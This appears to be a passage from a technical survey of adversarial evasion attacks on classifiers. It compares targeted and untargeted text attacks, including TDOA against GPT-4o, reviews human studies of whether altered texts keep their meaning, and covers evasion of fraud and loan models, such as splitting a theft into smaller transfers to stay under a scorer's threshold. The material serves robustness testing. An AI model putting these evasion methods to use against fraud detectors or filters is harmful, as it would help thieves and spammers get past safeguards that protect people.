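| Attack | Access | Success, untargeted | Success, targeted | Words changed, untargeted | Words changed, targeted | Queries, untargeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Scores | 54.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 17 | 18 |
| GA | Scores | 59.8% | 37.4% | 11.2% | 12.3% | 196 | 376 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 88.9% | 56.0% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 69 | 120 |
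| PSO | Scores | 91.9% | 72.8% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 141 | 446 |
| HydraText | Scores | 92.2% | 73.9% | 10.3% | 11.8% | 125 | 244 |
| GADe | Label only | 89.0% | 70.8% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 243 | 1,801 |
| HydraText | Label only | 94.9% | 82.6% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 481 | 2,681 |

PWWS is a greedy search like TextFooler, while the other attacks keep a whole population of altered texts and improve it over many rounds.

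The pattern was the same for the other two models. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the untargeted goal and the second for the targeted one:

| Attack | InferSent: success (%) | InferSent: words changed (%) | InferSent: queries | ESIM: success (%) | ESIM: words changed (%) | ESIM: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 60.5 / 31.1 | 11.0 / 11.4 | 17 / 17 | 54.3 / 26.5 | 10.9 / 12.0 | 17 / 18 |
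| GA | 68.8 / 44.2 | 11.6 / 12.7 | 128 / 272 | 60.4 / 32.8 | 11.7 / 13.0 | 178 / 380 |
| TextFooler | 94.0 / 59.9 | 11.3 / 11.9 | 63 / 115 | 90.3 / 52.5 | 11.2 / 12.1 | 68 / 126 |
| PSO | 95.4 / 74.3 | 11.2 / 11.5 | 89 / 421 | 93.3 / 70.5 | 11.6 / 12.4 | 130 / 526 |
| HydraText, scores | 95.2 / 74.7 | 10.8 / 11.3 | 111 / 234 | 93.4 / 70.9 | 10.8 / 11.8 | 126 / 262 |
| GADe, label only | 93.1 / 73.1 | 11.6 / 12.9 | 181 / 1,658 | 89.9 / 68.1 | 12.2 / 13.7 | 260 / 1,967 |
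| HydraText, label only | 98.4 / 84.3 | 9.9 / 11.4 | 258 / 4,192 | 96.3 / 79.1 | 10.5 / 12.2 | 524 / 3,824 |

Targeted attacks had a lower success rate than untargeted attacks in all 21 comparisons, by 12 to 38 percentage points. The share of words changed was higher by less than 2 points, but this may understate the extra difficulty because the average probably excludes failed attacks.

The goal also affected how the attacks compared. Against BERT, TextFooler was about 3 points behind score-based HydraText when any wrong label would do, but 18 points behind when the label had to be a particular one. TextFooler's greedy search seldom reconsiders a replacement, which probably matters more when the text has to reach a particular label. Untargeted results are therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a targeted attack.

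HydraText needed about twice as many queries for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones with access to scores, but between 6 and 16 times as many with access only to labels. Without scores, it tries random replacements until the target label appears. If a random rewording had a 40% chance of producing some wrong label but only a 5% chance of producing the target label, an untargeted attack would need 2.5 attempts on average and a targeted attack would need 20.

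Another difficulty is that GADe has to start from a text that already gets the target label. It looks for one by replacing words at random, and fails if it can't find one. The label-only attacks that Guo and colleagues compared also began with random replacements, so targeted versions of them could fail in the same way. Starting from a real example of the target class, as the fraud test does with legitimate purchases, doesn't work as well for documents, because synonym swaps can't turn an invoice into a credit note.

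HydraText succeeded more often with labels alone than with scores, but Liu and colleagues gave the two versions different lists of replacement words, and the label-only version used far more queries. The result therefore doesn't show that scores hurt the attack. The comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks is fairer because it kept the models, the limits and apparently the seeds the same.

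The size of the gap may still be specific to this experiment. Untargeted attacks could end at "neutral", which is probably the easiest wrong label to reach from either of the other two, but no targeted run used it as the target. Targeting a random wrong label might therefore have produced a smaller gap. The sentences were also short, so an attack had fewer words to change than it would in a long complaint.

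### Why the target label matters

Yang and colleagues tried every target label separately on AG's News, using 1,000 articles for each target. They attacked two networks that read whole words and one that reads characters. The table gives success rates for BU-SPOF, a version of their program that picks the successful text closest in meaning to the original, with the average number of words changed in brackets:

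| Model | Untargeted | To "world" | To "sports" | To "business" | To "science and technology" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level convolutional | 93.4% (4.2) | 95.6% (3.6) | 91.1% (5.5) | 93.8% (4.4) | 93.4% (4.4) |
| Word-level recurrent | 89.1% (5.7) | 90.8% (5.2) | 91.3% (5.4) | 91.0% (4.6) | 88.8% (5.1) |
| Character-level | 91.5% (3.6) | 66.0% (9.1) | 66.2% (8.8) | 81.0% (5.5) | 96.1% (2.8) |

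For the character-level network, the results depended heavily on the target label. Getting an article labelled "science and technology" took fewer than three changes on average and nearly always worked, while "world" took about nine changes and failed a third of the time. PWWS showed the same pattern on this network, with success rates from 33% for "world" to 82% for "science and technology". Yang and colleagues don't explain the pattern. One possible reason is that replacement words are often rarer than the originals, and so look more technical.

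For the word-level networks, several targeted rates are higher than the untargeted rate, which is puzzling because the untargeted goal should be easier. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the different choice of names may explain others.

A third possibility is that some articles already had the target label. AG's News has equal numbers of articles in its four classes, so about a quarter of a random sample would belong to each target class. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they removed these articles. If they counted them as successes, a reported rate of R would mean a rate of about (R − 25%) / 75% on the remaining articles. The character-level network's 66.0% for "world" would become about 55%, and all four rates for the recurrent network would fall below its untargeted rate.

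Even after that correction, attacks aimed at "science and technology" would succeed on about 95% of articles with the character-level network, compared with 91.5% for the untargeted attack. Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. The untargeted search probably missed errors that the targeted one could find, unless the names from the target class account for the higher rate.

### When "targeted" means correcting a mistake

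*Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (Lepekhin and Sharoff, 2021) uses "targeted" in a different sense. Its classifier, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, sorts English and Russian texts into ten genres, such as news, fiction and legal documents. Lepekhin and Sharoff used a modified TextFooler for both kinds of attack. The untargeted attacks altered correctly labelled texts to get any wrong label, while the "targeted" attacks altered mislabelled texts to get the correct one.

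The number of successes depended on how many synonyms TextFooler could try for each word, from 15 to 50:

| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label to any wrong one | 416–453 texts (33–36%) | 686–744 texts (47–51%) |
| Wrong label to the correct one | 233–254 texts (34–37%) | 317–328 texts (57–59%) |

Lepekhin and Sharoff describe their targeted attacks, which try to correct a wrong label, as considerably harder than their untargeted attacks, which try to make a correct label wrong. The percentages make the targeted attacks look slightly easier, but they are not comparable because they are calculated over different sets of texts. The counts imply about 1,264 English and 1,447 Russian texts for the untargeted attacks, and about 681 and 553 for the targeted ones.

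The untargeted base also seems too large. The Russian training set contained exactly 1,447 texts, which suggests that the untargeted percentages are shares of all the texts, including those TextFooler skipped because the classifier had already mislabelled them. If 553 of the 1,447 were mislabelled, TextFooler attacked the other 894 and succeeded on up to 744 of them, or 83%. The same calculation for English gives 78%. These estimates would support the description of the targeted runs as harder, but they depend on how Lepekhin and Sharoff chose their bases.

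Even with the right bases, the experiment couldn't show how much harder it is to reach a chosen wrong label. The two kinds of run used different seeds, and moving a text to its true label is the opposite of evasion. Moving it there may also be easier than reaching a random label, since when the classifier gets a text wrong, the true label is often its second choice.

In the untargeted runs, difficulty varied widely with the seed's own label. In successful attacks on English texts, TextFooler changed a median of 3 words in reviews and 26 in legal documents. In Russian, the medians were 3.5 for reviews and 25 for promotional texts.

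### Aiming at a distant label to cause any error

An attacker who would accept any wrong label can still target a particular one to guide the search better. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) use this idea to attack models whose set of labels varies. For example, a model that tags emotions might return "joy" for one message and "joy", "surprise" and "love" for another. A language model asked to choose from a list containing "joy" might answer "happy", which isn't on the list.

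Their attack, TDOA, gets only labels from the victim and works as follows:

1. Collect 50 texts and ask the victim to label them.
2. Turn each text and its labels into a vector, and sort the vectors into three groups. One group might contain mostly positive emotions and another mostly negative ones.
3. Train a substitute model to predict a text's group.
4. For each seed, find the group whose average vector is farthest from the seed's own. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
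5. Delete each word in turn to find the ones that most hold down the substitute's score for the farthest group, and replace those words with synonyms that raise the score.
6. Stop when the substitute predicts any different group, or when the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94.
7. Send the result to the victim.

The search is targeted, but success is measured as in an untargeted attack. For language models, any change from the original answer counts as a success. For models that return several labels, success is the share of the original labels that disappears. Wang and colleagues argue that the farthest group is a better direction to search in for texts near the substitute's decision boundary, where an ordinary transfer attack may stop too soon to fool the victim.

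With one query per text, TDOA changed GPT-4o's answers on 40.8% of short messages labelled with emotions, and GPT-4.1's on 50.3%. With five queries, the rates were 63.7% and 75.2%. These query counts leave out the 50 labelled texts that the attacker needs to train the substitute. OpenAI's models of late 2026 are much more capable than either victim, so the rates may not apply to them.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without aiming at the farthest group, and its average success rate was 37.1%, compared with 45.5% for the full method. One sentence in their paper reverses these figures, but 45.5% matches the full method's average in the main results. Aiming at the farthest group also lowered the average similarity to the original text from 0.978 to 0.969. Using more groups tends to make the farthest one more distant, and going from two groups to four raised the success rate from 38%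 to 50% but lowered similarity from 0.976 to 0.947. Some of the improvement therefore came from changing the texts more.

The definition of success is also broad. In the film-review test, a change from "very negative" to "negative" counts, and so could a switch from "joy" to "happy". For the document router, a tester would have to decide in advance whether an answer such as "bill" means "invoice". TDOA's results support aiming at a distant label to find more errors, but they don't measure how often an attacker can obtain a chosen label.

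### Planning a targeted test

**Number of runs.** For a classifier with 10 labels and a set of 100 seeds, an untargeted test takes 100 runs, while trying every wrong label takes 900. Even 900 runs would give only rough success rates for particular errors. If the seeds include 10 from each class, each of the 90 combinations of true label and target gets only 10 runs, and a success rate of 5 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 76%. The nine runs on each seed are also not independent, because a seed near one boundary may be near others, so the 900 runs contain less information than runs on 900 separate seeds would.

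**Choice of target.** The experiments above chose their targets in very different ways. The main options answer different questions:

| Target | What the test measures | For the invoice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | How easily the attacker can obtain the likeliest wrong label | Credit note |
| Random wrong label | Average difficulty across targets | Any of the other three |
| Least likely label | Whether the attacker can obtain even an improbable label | Complaint |
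| Most harmful label | The risk of one specific error | Depends on what the company does with each document |

Finding the runner-up or the least likely label requires scores, so a tester who sees only labels has to choose a target at random or by how much harm the error would cause. The label with the lowest starting score is not always the hardest to reach, so a tester has to try every target to find the hardest one. In the example, "contract" started well below "credit note", but one edit more than tripled its score.

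**Seeds already in the target class.** An invoice can't be used to test whether somebody can disguise another kind of document as an invoice, so the tester should remove invoices before running attacks with that target. The tester should also leave out documents that the router already mislabels, as in any test. The remaining seeds differ for each target, so to compare the two goals fairly, the tester should calculate the untargeted rate on the same seeds as the targeted rate.

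**Results for each pair of labels.** An average success rate can hide the error that matters most. If an attack made the router label credit notes as invoices 65% of the time but succeeded only 5% of the time on each of the other 11 combinations of true label and target, its average success rate would be 10%. Yang and colleagues' table would only partly reveal this weakness, because it reports each target separately but combines the seeds' true labels. A full table has a row for each true label, a column for each target, and the success rate and number of seeds in each cell.

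## Human studies of whether altered texts keep their meaning

An evasion attack succeeds only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Suppose a company sorts complaints into "late refund" and "refused refund", and a customer writes "My refund was delayed". If a tester changes "delayed" to "late" and the classifier returns "refused refund", the classifier has made a mistake. But if the tester changes "delayed" to "refused", "refused refund" is the correct label, so counting that output as a successful attack would penalise the classifier for a correct answer.

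Whether an altered text keeps its correct label depends on the list of labels as well as on the text, and keeping the label is usually easier than keeping the meaning. For example, the document router has a single label for complaints, so both altered versions would still be complaints, although the second makes a different accusation.

### Checks by the developers of attacks

TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, did well in its developers' own human check. Jin and colleagues took 100 film-review sentences from MR, altered to fool a small recurrent network, and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI, altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers carried out each task:

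| Task | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the grammar from 1 to 5 (original / altered) | 4.22 / 4.01 | 4.50 / 4.27 |
| Label both versions (share with the same label) | 92% | 85% |
| Compare the versions: similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

By these figures, 8% of the reviews and 15% of the pairs still got a different label after the change, though ordinary disagreement between readers may explain some of this. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced a genetic attack that uses evolutionary search to alter text, also reports that people labelled its altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

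### A clearer question and stricter limits

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that asking about similarity inflates such results, because people tend to call two sentences similar if most of the words match, even when the meaning has changed. Morris and colleagues instead showed online workers both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. They tested 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten answers per example on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

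Ratings averaged 3.28 for TextFooler's texts and 2.70 for the genetic attack's. Both are below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues proposed. On MR, TextFooler averaged 3.37, which is 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Its developers reported 0.91 for the same dataset. The two studies attacked different models, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap.

Some of the alterations clearly reversed the review's sentiment. Changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive, and changing "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" switched it from positive to negative. Many readers would agree with BERT's new label in both cases.

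In a separate task, workers saw single MR sentences and guessed whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They caught 57% of the altered sentences and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

Morris and colleagues then used workers' answers to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any text in which a grammar checker found new errors. The effect on attacks against BERT was dramatic:

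| Dataset | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not tested | not tested | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs from varied sources) | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, but this doesn't mean that as many of the original successes were invalid, because strict limits also block harmless swaps. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Removing that limit raised success on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. A more thorough search made little difference. Under the same limits, the genetic attack's search succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but needed about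 4,430 queries per text instead of 27. Attacks that paraphrase whole sentences might do better.

The experiments also cast doubt on retraining as a defence. Jin and colleagues had found that BERT became slightly harder to fool after training on TextFooler's output. Morris and colleagues averaged over five training runs and found no significant change in robustness from training on either TextFooler's texts or those produced under the strict limits. Training on TextFooler's texts also lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, perhaps because some of the texts no longer matched their labels.

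### Whether readers notice and accept altered texts

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 15 earlier attack papers. More than half had only two to six human judges, and three had none. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy's own study had 378 participants and covered nine word-level attacks and over 3,000 texts, all film or business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, and never both versions of the same text. They labelled each text positive or negative, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

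| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues count a text as invalid if readers mislabelled it after it was altered, which happened with 28% of the altered texts. But readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of that. The results for BAE and CLARE are bad even after allowing for this. Guessing between two labels would be right half the time, so these attacks often left readers with little idea whether the review was favourable.

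TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly lower than the figure for the original texts. Morris and colleagues' workers doubted that TextFooler preserved the meaning, but readers in this study could usually still tell praise from criticism. If an altered text only has to keep its label, most of TextFooler's successes against review classifiers are genuine classifier errors, and the success rates measured under the strict limits are much too low.

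The share of changed words had no significant effect on whether readers labelled a text correctly, although readers found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious. A cap on changed words therefore can't replace checking that the label is still correct. The study gave equal weight to small and large changes, up to 40% of the words, so its averages may differ from what the attacks normally produce.

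One of the paper's findings probably results from a mistake in coding the answers. The paper reports that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors (44.6%) than of those without (73.0%). But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis took "yes" to mean that there were errors, readers were actually more suspicious of texts with errors, as one would expect.

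An earlier evaluation, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), used both human judgements and automatic measures. It also found that most attacks fooled the classifier, but the altered texts often sounded unnatural and no longer matched their original labels.

### Whether the "synonyms" are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet instead of human judges to check word replacements. WordNet is a dictionary that lists synonyms for each sense of a word. The PWWS attack takes its replacements from WordNet but ignores which sense a word has in the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit, but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense of "recommend".

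Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. In one item about a poisoned politician, a scientist who had analysed his blood became one who "analyzed his lineage".

Other attacks choose replacement words from even looser lists. Among the 30 nearest words in the vector space that TextFooler uses, an average of 0.22 were right-sense synonyms, 1.01 were wrong-sense synonyms, and about 27 had no listed relation to the original word. When BERT filled the gap left by a hidden word, its top 30 suggestions included an average of only 0.08 right-sense synonyms, and some were antonyms.

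This standard is strict, because a word can fit a sentence without being a listed synonym. The software that guessed the sense of each original word also makes mistakes. Even a wrong-sense synonym may not change the label, since readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study still labeled about 75% of PWWS's altered reviews correctly.

### A newer attack with the same problem

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, describe an attack that almost always changes the label. They entered it in a 2024 competition, where it received the lowest scores in the human evaluation. Judges rated only 7% of its altered texts as keeping their original meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsense.

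These figures probably exaggerate the problem for other uses. All the judged texts came from a fact-checking task, where changing one word can change the claim, and 96% of them targeted a model trained to resist attacks. A changed claim may also keep its label, as when one false claim becomes another. Fazla and colleagues don't say how many texts or judges they used, so the margin of error is unknown.

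They suspect that the meaning changed because a language model filled in gaps, and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. Some nonsensical texts were still grammatical, such as one in which a band "stopped being pants" instead of "stopped being together". Across all the tasks, the attack inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times, probably because those words strongly affected the models' scores.

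Automatic similarity scores barely reflected this. The fact-checking texts aimed at the hardened model averaged 0.84 out of 1 for similarity of meaning and 0.97 for similarity of spelling.

### Why similarity scores miss changes of meaning

Most of these attacks measure similarity by the cosine between two text vectors, which come from a model called a sentence encoder. If the original were (3, 4) and the altered version (4, 3), for example, the score would be

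(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. TextFooler compares only the changed word and up to seven words on either side of it, rather than whole texts.

Changing one crucial word can have little effect on the similarity score. Suppose a very crude encoder gives every word its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and adds up the words to get a text's vector. If a complaint has 20 different words and an attack replaces one of them, the score is 19/20, or 0.95. The score is the same whether "delayed" becomes "late" or "refused".

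Real encoders are more sophisticated but have a similar weakness. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and scored the altered texts' similarity to the originals with the encoder that TextFooler uses. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score stayed above roughly 0.80, and many attacks accept any text that scores above 0.85 or a lower threshold. Chiang and Lee explain that most encoders aren't trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

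Besides checking sentence similarity, TextFooler compares individual words using vectors that place antonyms far apart. In Chiang and Lee's tests, these vectors distinguished antonyms almost perfectly from synonyms that matched the original word's sense, but they were not much better than chance at identifying synonyms of a different sense. BAE and CLARE check only sentence similarity, which may help explain why readers so often mislabelled their texts.

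Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form, but the checker that Morris and colleagues had used found only 0.97 errors per text.

Similarity scores are also limited for web requests, because a small change can break a request's format. In *WADBERT*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran five text attacks against a detector of malicious web requests. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.97, but in a revised version of the paper they warn that such scores don't guarantee valid syntax or a request that still does what the attacker wanted. For instance, a request that injects a database command may depend on an exact keyword or quotation mark. If an edit makes the request harmless, a detector that lets it through hasn't been evaded. Testers don't need human judges to check whether an altered request still works, because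 they can send it to an isolated copy of the website.

### Whether a text has to read naturally

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that spam, phishing and fake news have to convince people, so altered texts that look unnatural are not a relevant threat. The opposing view is that a fraudster or spammer needs a message that works, even if it reads badly. Someone who sends a million messages may need only a few replies. The study's results give this view some support, because about 40% of the altered texts raised no suspicion among readers. The questionnaire told participants about computer-altered text and asked them to look for it, which may have made them warier than ordinary readers.

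Some readers don't mind altered text as long as its meaning is intact. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF knowing that somebody has altered it. In other cases, nobody reads the text before the harm is done. If the router sends a disguised credit note straight to automatic payment, clumsy wording won't stop the payment.

The choice of limits can greatly change the measured success rate. With its original limits, TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of MR sentences. If 92% of those successes kept their label, as in Jin and colleagues' check, the valid success rate would be about 80%. Under Morris and colleagues' strict limits, the success rate was 10.6%. Testing a spam filter with the strict limits could therefore seriously understate the risk.

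Both groups accept that the right limits depend on the attacker and the setting. For a tester, the essential requirement is that the text still serves the attacker's purpose. A phishing email needs its link and a plausible reason to click on it, but not elegant prose. The text should have to sound natural only if a person who could stop the attack will read it first.

### What people should check, and on how many texts

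Human judges can check up to three things:

1. Which label does the text deserve? Judges should see altered and unaltered texts mixed together, and nobody should see both versions of the same text. The unaltered texts show how often judges make mistakes anyway.
2. Does the altered text still serve the attacker's purpose? For this, judges need both versions side by side and a specific question. For a credit note, they could check whether the supplier, amount and order number are the same and whether it is still clear who owes whom.
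3. Does the text look suspicious? This matters only if somebody would read it in time to prevent the harm.

The judges should know the task, so clerks who sort the company's mail would be better than online workers. Three judges per text, with a majority vote, is a reasonable minimum. One person's opinion is weak evidence, since in Morris and colleagues' study only about five of the ten workers on average chose the most common answer. Once each text has three judges, adding more texts is usually better than adding more judges. A thousand judgements would cover 100 texts with ten judges each, or 333 texts with three.

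The texts should be a random sample of the successful attacks, drawn separately for each attack method and goal, because validity varies so much between attacks. The 95% margin of error is widest when about half the successes are valid, at about 10 percentage points for 100 texts and 5 for 400.

In a small test, people can check every success. Suppose the attack gets 90 of the router plan's 150 credit notes labelled as invoices, and the judges reject 18 of those as invalid. Excluding the 18 could understate the success rate, because a real attacker who had ruined a document would try another wording. The tester should run the attack again on the 18 rejected credit notes, with the rejected changes forbidden, until it finds a valid version or uses up the query budget.

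## Experiments on fraud detection and other structured data

Human readers have to judge whether an altered text keeps its label. With payments, the label is rarely in doubt, because a payment on a stolen card is fraud whatever the thief buys. It is harder to judge whether the thief could have produced the altered record. With loans, the change may affect the label itself. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan may become more likely to repay it, so a model that changes its prediction may be right.

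### What counts as a valid change to a record

As in the earlier examples, an attack may directly change only fields that the attacker controls, every value must have a valid type and fall within a possible range, and linked fields must agree. The bank also computes history features, such as the number of transfers today or the average payment over 30 days, from earlier activity. These features must match the transactions that would really have taken place.

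Software can often restore a link between fields by recomputing one of them. In the loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, for example, the monthly instalment has to satisfy

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1),

where L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about 332. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,000, it must also lower the instalment to about 299.

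History features are harder, because the attacker changes them only by making transactions. Suppose a thief wants to move 900 euros out of an account that has made no other transfers today, and considers splitting the sum into three:

| | One transfer | First of three | Second of three | Third of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 900 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Transfers today | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total sent today | 900 | 300 | 600 | 900 |

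Splitting the transfer makes each amount smaller but raises the day's transfer count from one to three. A simple scorer might divide the amount by 1,000, add 0.2 for each earlier transfer that day, and flag anything above 0.6. It would flag a single 900-euro transfer, which scores 0.9. Three 300-euro transfers would score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the thief would get 600 euros before the scorer flagged the third. A thief who could wait until the next day to send the third would get all 900.

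An attack program that edits the finished record might lower the amount to 300 and leave the count at 1. That record is possible, but it describes a thief who takes 300 euros instead of 900. The program might also set the day's total to 100, which is impossible if the amount is 300.

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, point out that this makes standard image-style attacks impractical for bank transfers. Such an attack returns altered history features, but a customer can submit only transfers, and there may be no transfers that would produce those features. The attacks also did badly when the researchers assumed an insider could enter finished records directly. The best one fooled a substitute neural network on 99.3% of frauds, but only 16.1% of the altered records also fooled a random forest, a model that combines the votes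 of many decision trees.

### Applying the rules during the attack

A tester can run an attack without any rules and discard the impossible records afterwards, or correct the record after every step. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches by attacking neural networks to which they had full access. The table gives the average number of valid records whose label changed:

| How the attack handled the rules | Loans | Online payments |
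|---|---|---|
| Discarded invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
| Corrected the record after each step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| Corrected it and changed only fields under the attacker's control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

A tester who only discarded invalid records would have concluded that the loan model was almost impossible to fool.

The loan attack produced more valid label changes when it could alter only the fields that borrowers control. Before that restriction, 2,071 label changes were valid, which was 73% of the total and implies a total of about 2,830. With the restriction, the total stayed almost the same and every change was valid, so the loan model evidently relied heavily on those fields. On online payments, the same restriction removed 95% of the valid changes, because the model relied mostly on information that a thief can't set.

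These counts include any change of label, so some may be false alarms rather than missed frauds or defaults. The attack could move each value by at most 0.1 on a standardised scale. This is too little to turn one category into another, so the correction step presumably always restored the original category. A real thief can easily choose a different kind of merchant, so the figure of 4.3 may be too low.

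The black-box tests used the score-based Square Attack and discarded invalid records only after the attack had run. Performance was measured by PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks frauds above legitimate payments (1 is perfect). On online payments, when all the altered records counted, a neural network scored 0.109 and the tree-based model XGBoost scored 0.037. With the invalid records removed, XGBoost led by 0.548 to 0.432. But the neural network had scored almost exactly 0.432 before any attack, so the second ranking mostly reflects how the models perform when they are not attacked. Neither ranking shows which model would better resist an attacker who produces only valid records.

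XGBoost's PR-AUC on the public card data also varied with the attack. It was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, although the two attacks may have had different limits on the size of the change.

Training the neural network on altered records raised its PR-AUC under the attack that followed the rules. On loans, the score rose from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's score before any attack. On online payments, it rose from 0.412 to 0.453. However, the same attack produced both the training and test records. Clipping extreme values, a simpler defence, never helped and sometimes made the results worse.

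### A label-only search through mixed fields

Records mix numbers with categories, which complicates a search that sees only labels. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, propose a method that handles both:

1. Estimate how much each field influences the model's output, using a technique called SHAP.
2. Pick a field at random, favouring influential ones, and change it. Move a number by a random amount, then round it if necessary and keep it within its range. Replace a category with another valid one.
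3. Take larger and larger steps until the label changes. Save the last record that got the correct label and the first that got a wrong one.
4. Try a record halfway between the two. If it gets the correct label, it replaces the first saved record, and otherwise it replaces the second. Repeat until the two are close together.
5. Move the changed fields back towards their original values, starting with the one that contributes most to the total change. Undo any move that brings back the correct label.

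Suppose the scorer flags a payment of 900 and passes one of 100, with everything else equal. In step 4, it flags 500, passes 300, flags 400 and passes 350. After these four queries, the attacker knows the label changes between 350 and 400.

The method measures the total change as

d(x, x')² = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x'ⱼ)²,

where wⱼ is the influence of field j, so changing an influential field counts for more. The targeted version also favours changes that bring the record closer to the average of known examples with the target label.

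Kazoom and colleagues attacked eight kinds of model on five datasets, with at most ten rounds per record. The success rate of targeted attacks ranged from 95.4% to 100%. On credit card applications, the dataset closest to fraud detection, it was at least 95.7% for every model.

These rates probably overstate the danger, because some changes to the input also change the correct answer. One dataset describes a balance scale by the weight and distance on each side. If the left side has a weight of 2 and the right side a weight of 3, both at distance 3, the scale tips right, because 3 × 3 is more than 2 × 3. Changing the left weight to 4 makes it tip left, so a model that changes its answer is correct. Another dataset records finished games of tic-tac-toe, where changing a square can change the winner or produce an impossible board. The attack success rate was 100% for all eight models on both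 datasets.

The results also give little evidence of how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones, because three of the five datasets have only two labels, which makes the two kinds of attack the same. The results count rounds, each of which can take several queries, so they don't show how many attempts an attacker would need. SHAP usually works from a model's scores, so an attacker who sees only labels would need a substitute model or many extra queries for the first step.

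### Why the attack needs the bank's own cut-off

Fraud models are trained on so few frauds that they seldom give a high score, so banks often set the cut-off well below 0.5. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, show how a low cut-off can mislead a tester. They used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. Their XGBoost model had a cut-off of 0.192 and caught 82 (91%) of the risky applications in the test set.

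Three attacks from the ART library failed on all 82 of these applications. The library used a cut-off of 0.5, but the model's was lower, so each attack stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, while the model was still rejecting the application. With the correct cut-off, all three attacks succeeded every time.

At first, many of the altered applications contained impossible values. HopSkipJump was the worst, with 87% of its values unrealistic. The researchers then made the attacks round fields that require whole numbers, restore valid categories and leave four fields unchanged, including the applicant's age and credit history. The success rate stayed at 100%. One attack got an application accepted by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127. In the dataset's coding, the application now reported no checking account instead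 of a small balance, which a lender might be able to check.

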